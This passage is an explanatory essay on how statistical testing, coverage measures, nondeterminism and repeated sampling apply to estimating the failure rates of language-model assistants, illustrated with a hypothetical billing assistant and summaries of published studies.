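Running the same number of tests in each class works very well if the failures are in the small class and badly if they are in the large one. A tester who doesn't know where the failures are can play safe by sampling each class in proportion to its size. Chen and colleagues report a proof that, for a given number of tests, this is the only allocation that never does worse than random testing, whatever the program. The gain over random testing is usually small. In an experiment on published programs with planted errors, a refined form of proportional sampling improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average, and by almost nothing for some programs.

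The choice of tests also affects what a clean result supports. If 100 random conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 3%. Fifty clean tests from each class give a weaker bound of about 5.2%, because fee conversations make up nine-tenths of the traffic and, with only 50 tests, could be failing at a rate of up to 5.8%. Using more classes does not solve the problem. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that one clean test in each of 100 classes supports only a failure probability below about 1 in 25.

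Hamlet and Taylor still call partition testing an essential part of software development. They consider it the only way to look for catastrophic failures that are too rare to turn up in random tests, and they recommend testing hardest where there is reason to suspect faults, such as in code by the least experienced programmer or a routine changed late in the design. A red team follows the same advice when it concentrates on the kinds of request that broke the previous model. This is debug testing, which chooses classes where faults seem likely, so it is good for finding faults but bad for estimating how often a user will meet one.

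### Combinations of a few factors

Combinatorial testing is based on a different assumption, that failures depend on only a few factors at once. One medical ventilator, for example, could fail when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing each setting on its own could have missed this failure, but a set of tests covering every pair of settings would have caught it.

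The reduction in tests can be large. Ostrand and Balcer describe a command that searches a file for a pattern. They list seven characteristics that might matter, such as the length of the pattern and whether it contains quotation marks, each with two to four possible values. These values give 1,944 combinations, some of them impossible, but eighteen well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of values from different characteristics.

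Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, argue from records of real failures that such testing can sometimes be as good as trying everything. If no fault needs more than, say, four particular values to trigger it, tests that include every combination of four values will trigger every fault. The US standards institute NIST, where Kuhn works, reports in *Our Research Program* that failures in medical devices involved one to four interacting variables, and that the number was never above six in thousands of failure reports from various kinds of software. Kuhn (2012) wrote that most failures involved only one or two, and that more empirical work was needed. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite investigations in which testing all pairs could have identified anywhere from 50% to 97% of the faults. Covering every combination of six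 values takes a large share of the possible tests when there are few characteristics. For the search command, it would take at least 972 tests, half of all the combinations.

Some parts of a language model's situation fit this scheme. The billing company could list the customer's language, the type of account, whether a payment is overdue, and which policy document the assistant retrieves, and then test every pair of values. This is a sensible way to find problems such as a document that the assistant misreads only when the customer writes in Spanish.

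Prompts are a poor fit for combinatorial testing. Kuhn and colleagues claim that it is nearly exhaustive only when the variables have a small set of discrete values and the software does not depend on complex sequences of events. A customer's message can take too many forms to meet the first condition. Testers can vary factors such as length, tone and spelling, but a failure may depend on something that nobody thought to list. A conversation is also a sequence of events in which each reply depends on everything before it. Kuhn's evidence comes from databases, servers, browsers and medical devices, so it does not show whether the failures of language models involve few factors in any useful sense.

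### Why similar inputs can behave differently

In ordinary code, programmers can deliberately make inputs equivalent. Zhao gives the example of a calculator that removes spaces before doing the sum, so "17+25" and "17 + 25" become the same calculation and a test of one also tests the other. Language models have no such step to make all the ways of asking about a late fee equivalent. No specification defines which messages belong together, and the program's paths can't be used to group them, because a typical network puts every prompt through the same layers of multiplication and addition. Some researchers have studied the activity of individual neurons as a possible substitute.

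An image classifier can label one picture correctly and mislabel another that looks identical. Starting from the correctly labelled picture, a researcher can calculate how the classifier's output responds to each pixel, then change every pixel very slightly in the direction that favours a wrong label. The result is called an adversarial example. One common explanation is that small changes add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and 150,000 tiny changes that all push the output in the same direction can change it a lot, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. The classifier may therefore label almost all pictures that look like the original correctly and still fail on some that random tests would hardly ever find but an attacker can find in seconds.

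With text, even changes that aren't malicious can affect a model's accuracy. Zhao reports that Sclar and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023, on prompts that included a few worked examples. Its accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats of the same prompt that had the same meaning. The choice of format could also affect how models compared with one another. The 76-point gap was the largest they found, and the model is now several generations old, so the figure doesn't show how large the problem is today. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence of improvement in 2024, when they compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. According to Zhao's summary, the models adapted to follow instructions were more stable across prompts but also gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible.

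Even a gap of 76 points shows only that the class is mixed. Estimating how often this causes failures in service requires knowing which formats people use.

Testers sometimes try to group inputs into classes using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Testers hope that one message can represent others with similar embeddings. But "Can I still dispute a charge from March?" and "Can I still dispute a charge from May?" may have very similar embeddings and different correct answers if the company allows 90 days for disputes. Zhao points out that similar embeddings do not establish that two inputs contain the same request. Even inputs that do contain the same request can carry different risks of failure.

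### Sampling the wordings

Since a class of messages is mixed, the natural repair is to measure the mixture. Zhao's proposal, which he calls local probabilistic robustness, treats each demand as a distribution of the concrete inputs that people use to express it. Let $K(x \mid d)$ be the share of customers with demand $d$ who express it as input $x$, and let $f(x)$ again be the chance of failure on that input. The failure probability for the demand is

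$$r(d) = \sum_x K(x \mid d)\, f(x),$$

and its local probabilistic robustness is $1 - r(d)$. Weighting each $r(d)$ by how often the demand occurs and adding them up gives the overall failure probability.

Suppose that 70% of customers with a certain refund question ask it plainly, and the assistant fails on 0.1% of these. Another 25% wrap the question in a long complaint, where it fails on 1%, and the remaining 5% paste in a chain of emails, where it fails on 20%. Then

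$$r = 0.7 \times 0.001 + 0.25 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.0132.$$

The failure probability is about 1.3%, thirteen times what a test of the plain wording would suggest, and most of it comes from the pasted emails. This estimate is much less certain if the company does not know how common those emails are. If 15% of customers paste in emails and only 60% ask plainly, the failure probability rises to 3.3%. When the distribution is uncertain, Zhao suggests taking the worst result over a set of plausible distributions. By that measure, the refund question would fail the 2.5% limit, although it would be well within the limit under the company's first guess.

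The argument now depends on the justification for $K$. A language model can easily generate 300 paraphrases, but this gives no reason to believe customers write that way. Zhao names better sources, including users' edits to their own messages, naturally occurring alternative phrasings, and studies in which people put a given request in their own words. Someone must check that each variation still makes the same request and has the same acceptable answers. Testers can then compare versions of $K$ by how well they predict failures on real wordings that nobody used to build them.

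The method also takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant fails on fewer than 1% of the wordings of one question, testers need 299 independent wordings without a failure. At five minutes of review each, that is about 25 hours of work. For 1,000 different questions, it is 299,000 conversations, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. Paraphrases derived from a handful of originals are not independent, so testers who rely on them would need even more.

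A company that wants only the overall failure rate can avoid most of this testing. Conversations drawn at random from real use are already in the customers' own words, so 299 of them without a failure support the 1% claim for the service as a whole, and Zhao warns against counting the variation in wording a second time. Separate tests are worth running when a question rarely turns up in a random sample and a wrong answer to it would be serious. The company will also have the fewest real messages showing how people ask those questions.

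## Do coverage measures show when testing is complete?

A team that has tested many questions in many wordings still has to decide when to stop. Programmers often decide by measuring what percentage of the program's code their tests have run. The rule for measuring this is called a coverage criterion. Researchers have tried to do the same for neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code.

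### Code coverage

Statement coverage, the simplest measure, is the share of a program's statements that at least one test has run. Decision coverage also requires the tests to produce both outcomes of every yes/no decision in the code. Suppose an aircraft's software opens the thrust reversers only if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is carrying weight. A test with the lever pulled and the wheels spinning runs every statement. A second test with the lever not pulled completes decision coverage. But both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten to check for weight on the landing gear.

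Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) would expose that mistake. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | Lever pulled | Wheels spinning | Weight on gear | Reversers should open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

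Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, 1 and 3 only in the wheels, and 3 and 4 only in the weight. Three conditions have eight combinations, so MC/DC needs half as many tests as trying them all. With ten conditions it can take as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024. The avionics standard DO-178C requires MC/DC for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and it accepts decision or statement coverage for less critical software. Testers must first write tests from the requirements, then measure coverage to find code those tests missed. If no test has run a piece of code, a test may be missing, or the code may do something the requirements don't call for.

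A program can achieve full MC/DC and still be wrong. Suppose the programmer wrote the decision so that the reversers open when exactly one of the two sensors responds. All four tests pass and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty decision. In a normal landing the wheels spin and the gear carries weight, so the reversers would stay shut on nearly every flight. A test of a normal landing would catch the fault, but coverage would be 100% with or without that test.

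Coverage cannot be converted into a failure probability because it counts each line once, however often that line runs in use. A program with 60% coverage may be very reliable if the untested code handles situations that rarely arise. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites research on ordinary software that found no strong correlation between code coverage and how well a set of tests detects defects.

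### From lines of code to neurons

Every prompt goes through the same layers of arithmetic, so even "hello" runs practically all of a language model's code and uses every weight, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. One test therefore gives practically complete statement coverage. Some large models send each token through only part of their weights, but a modest variety of texts would probably use all the parts. *TensorFuzz* (2018) notes for similar reasons that coverage methods for traditional programs do not carry over straightforwardly to neural networks.

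Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons. A neuron is a unit of the network that combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. It counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\left|\{\,n \in N : \max_{x \in T} \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ is the set of tests, and $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, scaled between 0 and 1 within its layer. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, sets of 100 images covered an average of 86% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

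DeepXplore altered images until similar networks disagreed about them, while also trying to activate new neurons. The disagreement served as the oracle, so nobody had to label the images. Its images achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly chosen ones. This shows that a search can raise neuron coverage, but not whether the extra coverage is useful.

Other researchers measured neuron activity in finer detail. DeepGauge, a set of criteria described in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), divides the range of each neuron's activations during training into $k$ sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. It also counts the neurons that the tests push outside that range. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC so that tests must show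 one neuron independently affecting another in the next layer. Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an input's activations are compared with those the network produced on its training data, and a good test set should contain surprising inputs.

A more recent criterion, Neural Coverage (Yuan and colleagues, 2023), uses no thresholds and measures how widely the activations in each layer vary, alone and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that this measure can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set includes the first two tests. Yuan and colleagues ignored any test that lowers the measure, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found that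 a different order could lower it by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so no value shows that testing is complete.

### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, suspected that tools that raised coverage had found errors mainly because they were searching for adversarial examples, and that coverage had little to do with it. In preliminary experiments, they found adversarial examples almost everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs occupied very little of it.

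Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link between neuron coverage and errors on a larger scale. They used eight networks that recognized digits, classified photographs or steered a car. For each test set, they started with 100 images and altered them with one of two standard attack algorithms to cause errors. They added a term that pushed the algorithms to activate more neurons, and varied its strength from zero to very high. This produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images in total. For each of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that caused errors.

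The correlation was strong and positive in only two of the 64 cases, both from the same small digit network under the same attack, and negative in 33. The average share of images that caused errors fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at its highest strength. Part of this fall must come from the design, since an algorithm that also has to activate more neurons will do worse at causing errors. But a coverage measure that tracked faults should have produced more than two strong positive correlations.

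Raising coverage also distorted the tests. One experiment altered 30 images of each digit to make a set with about 40% higher coverage, and the network labelled 45% of the altered images as eights. Eights activate more neurons than other digits, so making other digits look more like eights was an easy way to raise coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues also point out that one picture containing both a car and a stop sign can activate the neurons for each, so a test set may never show a car without a stop sign. They claim only that neuron coverage makes a poor target, not that it is useless.

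Their faults were all adversarial, but a reliability claim is about ordinary inputs, for which the evidence is no better. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan and colleagues, 2023) reports that several studies found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of errors on natural inputs, even where one existed for adversarial inputs. Raising coverage has also failed to improve models. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained models on inputs from a coverage-guided tool, and the models did not improve as their coverage rose.

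### Neuron coverage in language models

Nearly all of this research used networks that process images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven neuron coverage criteria on open language models in *Antidote or Placebo?*. The six models were ALBERT, BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and Llama, and they ranged in size from 12 million parameters (ALBERT) to 7 billion (Llama). The criteria were basic neuron coverage, the DeepGauge sections, two counts of activations outside the training range, two versions of Neural Coverage, and a measure of causal links between neurons. Some models classified texts, for example by deciding whether two questions meant the same thing, and some also translated or summarized.

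In the first experiment, Ren and colleagues collected 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a small change that left the model's answer as it was, such as "Htow" for "How", and the other had a similar change that caused an error, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". Both kinds of copy raised coverage by almost the same amount. In the models built like GPT-2 and Llama, the harmless copies increased the share of neurons pushed outside their training range by 21.6 percentage points, and the copies that caused errors increased it by 22.1. Across all criteria and models, the copies that caused errors raised coverage by an average of about 0.3 points more (the paper gives both 0.28% and 0.32%). Several of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small for a tester to tell from a rise in coverage whether new tests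 are exposing failures.

BERT is the clearest example of why full coverage does not show that testing is complete. At a threshold of 0.25, the 5,000 inputs that it classified correctly already covered 100% of its neurons, so adding thousands of slightly altered inputs that it misclassified could not increase coverage.

The criteria did better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with sets made up mostly of altered copies of a few texts. In 44 of the 55 cases in their tables, the coverage figures ranked the sets correctly by variety. In another experiment, they compared sets of texts from a single category with a set drawn from two, and coverage ranked them as expected in 30 of 33 cases. Most of the exceptions came from Neural Coverage or from thresholds so low that coverage was already near its maximum.

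In the last experiment, a program altered texts at random to produce 10,000 new ones, of which 1,589 caused errors. When the program also kept any text that raised basic neuron coverage and altered it again, 1,604 caused errors. Using three coverage criteria together raised the number to 2,045, 29% more than random alteration alone. This is a real gain for debug testing, although the experiment compared equal numbers of texts, not equal computing time. Measuring coverage takes time, especially on the translation and summarization tasks, where the combined method ran for more than two hours. Ren and colleagues do not report how long random alteration took.

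Similar patterns appeared in models of 110 million and 7 billion parameters, but the largest current models are far bigger. None of the experiments involved open conversation, where a model can fail in many more ways than by choosing the wrong label.

### How often will the next test show something new?

Fuzzing, which is automated testing with large numbers of random inputs, raises the stopping problem in its purest form, because a fuzzer can run for ever. In 2018 Marcel Böhme proposed that testers treat fuzzing as species discovery. An ecologist who traps insects cannot count the species that have never entered a trap, but can estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to a new one. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If $f_1$ is the number of species that have turned up exactly once in $n$ catches, the estimate is

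$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The reason is that if we set aside one of the $n$ catches, its species will be missing from the rest only if it was caught exactly once. So $f_1$ of the $n$ catches would have been new species if they had come last, and the chance that the next catch is a new species should be about $f_1/n$.

Suppose the billing company draws 10,000 conversations at random from real use and sorts them by topic and outcome. It finds 60 types, 12 of which occur only once. The chance that the next conversation is of a new type is then about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. If five types occurred twice, the usual formula for the error gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.03% to 0.21%. In a service with a million conversations a day, about 1,200 a day would at first fit none of the 60 types.

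An ordinary program comes with a natural way to sort its behaviours, since two inputs either follow the same path through the code or do not. With a language model, the testers have to choose. The same 10,000 conversations could give any of these results (the numbers are invented):

| How the testers sort the conversations | Types found | Types found once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
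| Answered, passed to a person, or abandoned | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Topic and outcome | 60 | 12 | 0.12% |
| Topic, outcome, policy cited and tone | 900 | 310 | 3.1% |
| Exact wording | 9,900 | 9,850 | 98.5% |

All four estimates can be correct, because each measures something different. The first looks reassuring only because its types are so broad that no output can count as new, and the last is high because the model hardly ever repeats itself word for word. The company has to decide which differences matter before it looks at the results, because otherwise it can choose types that give almost any estimate it wants.

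A new type of conversation is not necessarily a failure, and a familiar type can contain failures if its conversations do not all turn out alike. To estimate reliability, it is more useful to sort only the failures by type. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 conversations failed in 15 different ways, and six of those ways occurred only once each. The failure probability is about 0.4%, which includes failures of kinds not yet seen. The chance that the next conversation fails in a new way is about 0.06%, or six in 10,000. If the company could repair all 15 kinds without breaking anything else, the failure probability would fall to about 0.06%. This is only a forecast, so the repaired assistant would still need a fresh test.

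If no type occurs exactly once, the estimated chance of a new type is zero, even though unseen types may remain. The testers can then keep their list of types fixed and draw more conversations. If 3,000 in a row show no new type, the chance of one is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Both calculations require independent random draws from real use. A fuzzer that keeps returning to inputs that produced new behaviour no longer draws at random, so its count of rare behaviours can be misleading.

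### What a coverage figure is good for

Low coverage is useful because it can show that a test set has missed something. If the billing assistant relies on 40 policy documents and the test conversations used only 31, the company knows which nine to test next. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that neuron coverage could similarly reveal that 5,000 test prompts are mostly copies of one another, although the testers could probably find that out more easily by comparing the texts.

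High coverage is only weak evidence that testing is complete. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that a test set with high neuron coverage may share the biases of the training set. If the model never learned to recognize some feature of customers' messages, it may have no neurons for that feature, so the tests can cover every neuron without including it. Coverage is therefore more useful for finding situations that are too rare in a random sample of conversations than for deciding when to stop testing.

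Code coverage still applies to the ordinary software around the model, such as the program that looks up a customer's account. Decision coverage can reveal a branch of that program that no test has run, and that branch might open the wrong account.

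## What changes when the same input can give different outputs?

Under coverage criteria, a test is finished once it has run, but a language model can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. The elicitation probability is the chance that a fixed input produces a given behaviour, such as a wrong refund date. When the behaviour is a failure, this probability is the $f(x)$ in the formula for the failure probability.

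### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation comes from the random draw of each token. The network gives every token $i$ a score $y_i$, and the sampling program turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature $T$:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at temperature 1 the next token is "five" with probability 0.4 and "three" with probability 0.3, so "five" is 1.33 times as likely. Halving the temperature squares this ratio, to about 1.8, and lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the ratio to about 18. At temperature 0 the program takes the token with the highest score.

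A model set to temperature 0 does not reliably give the same answer every time, though users often choose that setting for this reason. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

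The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab got results identical to the last bit when it ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics chip. This is evidence against the popular explanation that the order varies because a chip's many cores finish at unpredictable moments.

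One study found that the same prompt can get different answers because servers process requests in batches, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Someone who sends the same prompt twice may get two answers because the server was busier the second time. When two tokens are almost tied, the resulting tiny difference determines which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice.

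These differences can affect whether an answer is right. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, 2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs. On 100 college mathematics questions, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o was right at least once on 88 questions and right all ten times on only 44. The researchers could only guess at the cause, because outside companies ran the models. But Llama-3-8B gave repeatable results when they ran it on their own machines without the usual optimizations for speed.

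With some newer models, testers cannot set the temperature to 0. The experiments in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) requested it wherever possible. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and two OpenAI models rejected the setting, and Google's Gemini models accepted it but ignored it.

Faults in the service around the model add another kind of variation, which comes and goes without users knowing why. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that at first sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. After a routine change to how the company spread its traffic, that share reached 16% in the worst hour. Once a request went to a wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too. Another bug sometimes dropped the most likely token, but only for certain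 batch sizes and configurations. Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Testers who ran all their repeats in one session that month might have hit the faulty servers nearly every time or not at all, and their results would have looked consistent either way. Spreading the repeats over several days and accounts shows more accurately what users get.

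### Repeatable and still wrong

Engineers can remove the effect of batching. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the numerical routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new routines instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for a repeatable answer could cut the output speed of its whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this is why people use such methods mainly for debugging and verification.

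The extra time needed to make outputs repeatable is falling. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report repeatable outputs from two open models for 4% to 17% more time per token than the standard settings need. Existing repeatable modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as the standard settings. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found that outputs can change with the number of chips that share a model, as well as with batch size, and proposed a remedy. A company that runs an open model on its own fixed hardware and software can therefore get identical outputs with a modest slowdown, while customers of a commercial service depend on the provider for repeatability.

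Identical outputs help engineers reproduce a failure and check a repair, but they do not make the model more reliable. If the billing assistant always answers a question with the same wrong date, it will be wrong in all 1,000 repeats of a test. Even a small change to a prompt also creates a new input. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), which tested GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, the number of distinct texts was 24% of the number of runs when the prompts were identical and 57% when they were slightly altered.

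Testing at temperature 0 can also give the wrong failure rate for a service that runs at a higher temperature. Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, gives an example with true/false questions in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions from one third to 1, so its average score is 67%. At temperature 0 it always gives the likelier answer, so it gets a question right whenever its chance was above one half, and its score rises to 75%. Testers would then report a 25% failure rate for a service that fails 33% of the time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores unless the lower temperature is the one under study.

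### What a single pass shows

If a prompt fails 1% of the time, a single test has a 99% chance of missing the problem. If testers run the prompt 300 times, they have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, by the rule of three.

| Passes in a row on one prompt | Failure probability ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance that a prompt with a 1% failure probability does this well |
|---|---|---|
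| 1 | above 95% | 99% |
| 5 | above 45% | 95% |
| 10 | above 26% | 90% |
| 100 | above 3% | 37% |
| 300 | above 1% | 5% |

A single pass is therefore almost no evidence that the model answers a prompt reliably. If 1,000 customers a day ask a question that the assistant gets wrong 1% of the time, about ten of them will get a wrong answer. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 1% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Much rarer answers take far more repeats to find, and researchers have sampled 10,000 answers to some harmful queries.

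### New prompts or more repeats

Testers with a limited budget have to choose between trying more prompts and repeating the ones they have. Suppose they draw $m$ prompts at random from real use, run each one $k$ times, and average the results to estimate the failure rate. Their estimate can be off because they happened to draw unusually hard or easy prompts, and also because the answers to those prompts vary by chance. Let $V_b$ be the variance between the prompts' failure probabilities. Let $V_w$ be the average variance within a prompt, which is the average of $f(1-f)$. Running each prompt $k$ times divides the within-prompt variance by $k$, and averaging over $m$ prompts divides both variances by $m$:

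$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{V_b}{m} + \frac{V_w}{mk}$$

For a fixed budget of $N = mk$ answers, the variance is $(kV_b + V_w)/N$. Repeating prompts increases the variance, so the best way to estimate the average rate is to collect one answer to each of $N$ different prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a similar average, assuming that getting new prompts takes no extra resources.

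If one billing question in ten makes the assistant fail 20% of the time and the others never make it fail, the overall failure rate is 2%, $V_b$ is 0.0036 and $V_w$ is 0.016. With 1,000 answers in total, the choices compare as follows.

| Prompts | Answers to each | Standard error of the estimated 2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.44 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.72 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1.94 points |

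With only ten prompts, the standard error is almost as large as the rate itself. Real prompts also cost money to collect and check. If a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as another answer to an old one, the best number of answers per prompt is about $\sqrt{c\,V_w/V_b}$. In this example, that is about seven when $c = 10$.

Miller's paper treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set and recommends reporting a standard error beside each score. For a score $s$ on $n$ independent pass/fail questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, a well-known statistical formula that the paper brought into the evaluation of language models. A model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. The standard error is larger when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with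 several questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points for one of Anthropic's models, about three times the 0.44 points that the simple formula gave.

Repeating each question is more useful when no more questions can be added. In Miller's example of comparing two models on 198 questions, the smallest difference that the test would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. But repeats cannot reduce the variance between questions, so the benefit soon levels off.

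NIST's *New Report* separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, $V_b/m$ drops out because no other questions matter, and enough repeats can make the estimate as precise as needed. A claim about reliability in real use requires an estimate of generalized accuracy.

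*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyzed MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, and attributed about 80% of the variance to differences between questions. The best plan was to use every available question, then try different wordings of the prompt. Testers who stopped after one wording could not reduce their error any further.

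The average failure rate does not show which prompts are most likely to fail. In the billing example, running 1,000 different questions once each would produce about 20 failures, while about 80 other questions with the same 20% failure probability would pass. With ten runs, each question with a 20% failure probability would have an 89% chance of failing at least once. To find the worst prompts in a given set, such as a list of requests for dangerous information, testers therefore have to run each prompt repeatedly.

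### Repeated sampling in practice

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, published in April, ran safety prompts repeatedly. In a preliminary phase, a small open model, Gemma 3N E4B, answered each prompt 100 times at each of three temperatures. Its failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The 5.5% rate applies only to this model and does not by itself show that its answers varied, since the rate would be the same if 5.5% of the prompts failed every time. Broadwater reports that some prompts in the main phase switched between refusal and compliance under identical settings, but describes them only as a "non-trivial subset".

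The main phase used about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the same Gemma model. In a typical shallow test, with three answers per prompt at temperature 0, the average failure rate was 14.4%, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures. Broadwater then collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. For most prompts, the estimated failure probability stabilized only after 20 to 50 answers. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

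Broadwater concludes that shallow tests systematically underestimate the risk. They do underestimate how many prompts can fail, because repeating the prompts can only increase the number found to fail. But one answer per prompt gives an estimate of the average failure rate that is correct on average, though noisier. The shallow results also suggest that most of the variance lay between prompts. If every answer had had an independent 14.4% chance of failing, only about 63% of the combinations would have passed three times in a row. The combinations that failed at all did so in about 2.4 of their three answers on average.

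Testers can save effort by using the results so far to decide which prompts to repeat. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method that repeats the prompts whose results are still uncertain. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts for testing whether models resist harmful requests, the method had covered only 51% of the prompts after an average of two answers per prompt, and all of them after an average of four. Until a prompt was tried, the estimate for it came entirely from the prior.

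## Who decides whether an open-ended answer is a failure?

Repeated sampling produces far more answers than a person can read. Broadwater's main phase produced roughly 150,000, and an oracle had to sort them into failures and successes.

Testers call the difficulty of finding a good oracle the oracle problem. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued in 1982 that some programs are in effect untestable, either because no oracle exists or because working out the right output by other means is too hard. Scientific software is often like this. People write a program to simulate a star, for example, because they don't already know the answer.

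Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call an oracle sound if it never accepts a wrong output and complete if it never rejects a right one. An oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but in general no oracle is both. They add that one could argue, on purely philosophical grounds, that people are perfect oracles, if "correct" means whatever a person judges to be correct.

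Failures are harder to identify in open-ended text. A sorting program has one right output for each list, but the billing assistant can tell a customer in hundreds of acceptable ways that a refund will arrive on Friday. Customers may also disagree about whether a reply is brisk or rude, and Zhao points out that the people recruited to rate answers may not resemble the people who use the service. Because harm comes in degrees, the company has to decide how much counts as a failure.

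Testers also have to decide how to count answers that avoid the question. If an assistant answers 70 questions correctly, declines 20 and gets 10 wrong, its failure rate is 10% or 30%, depending on whether declining counts as a failure.

### Substitutes for a perfect oracle

The simplest substitute is a program that compares the model's answer with a reference answer. This works well for multiple-choice tests but badly for the refund question, because a program that looks for "Friday" would reject "in three days" and accept "not before Friday".

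An executable check runs a model's code against a set of tests, or inspects what an agent has done. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a simulated environment with 511 tools, in which an agent might have to read product photos and fill a shopping cart. A program compares the cart's final contents with the expected ones. This comparison doesn't show whether the agent misinformed the user along the way, so a model judge also assesses the whole run on five criteria.

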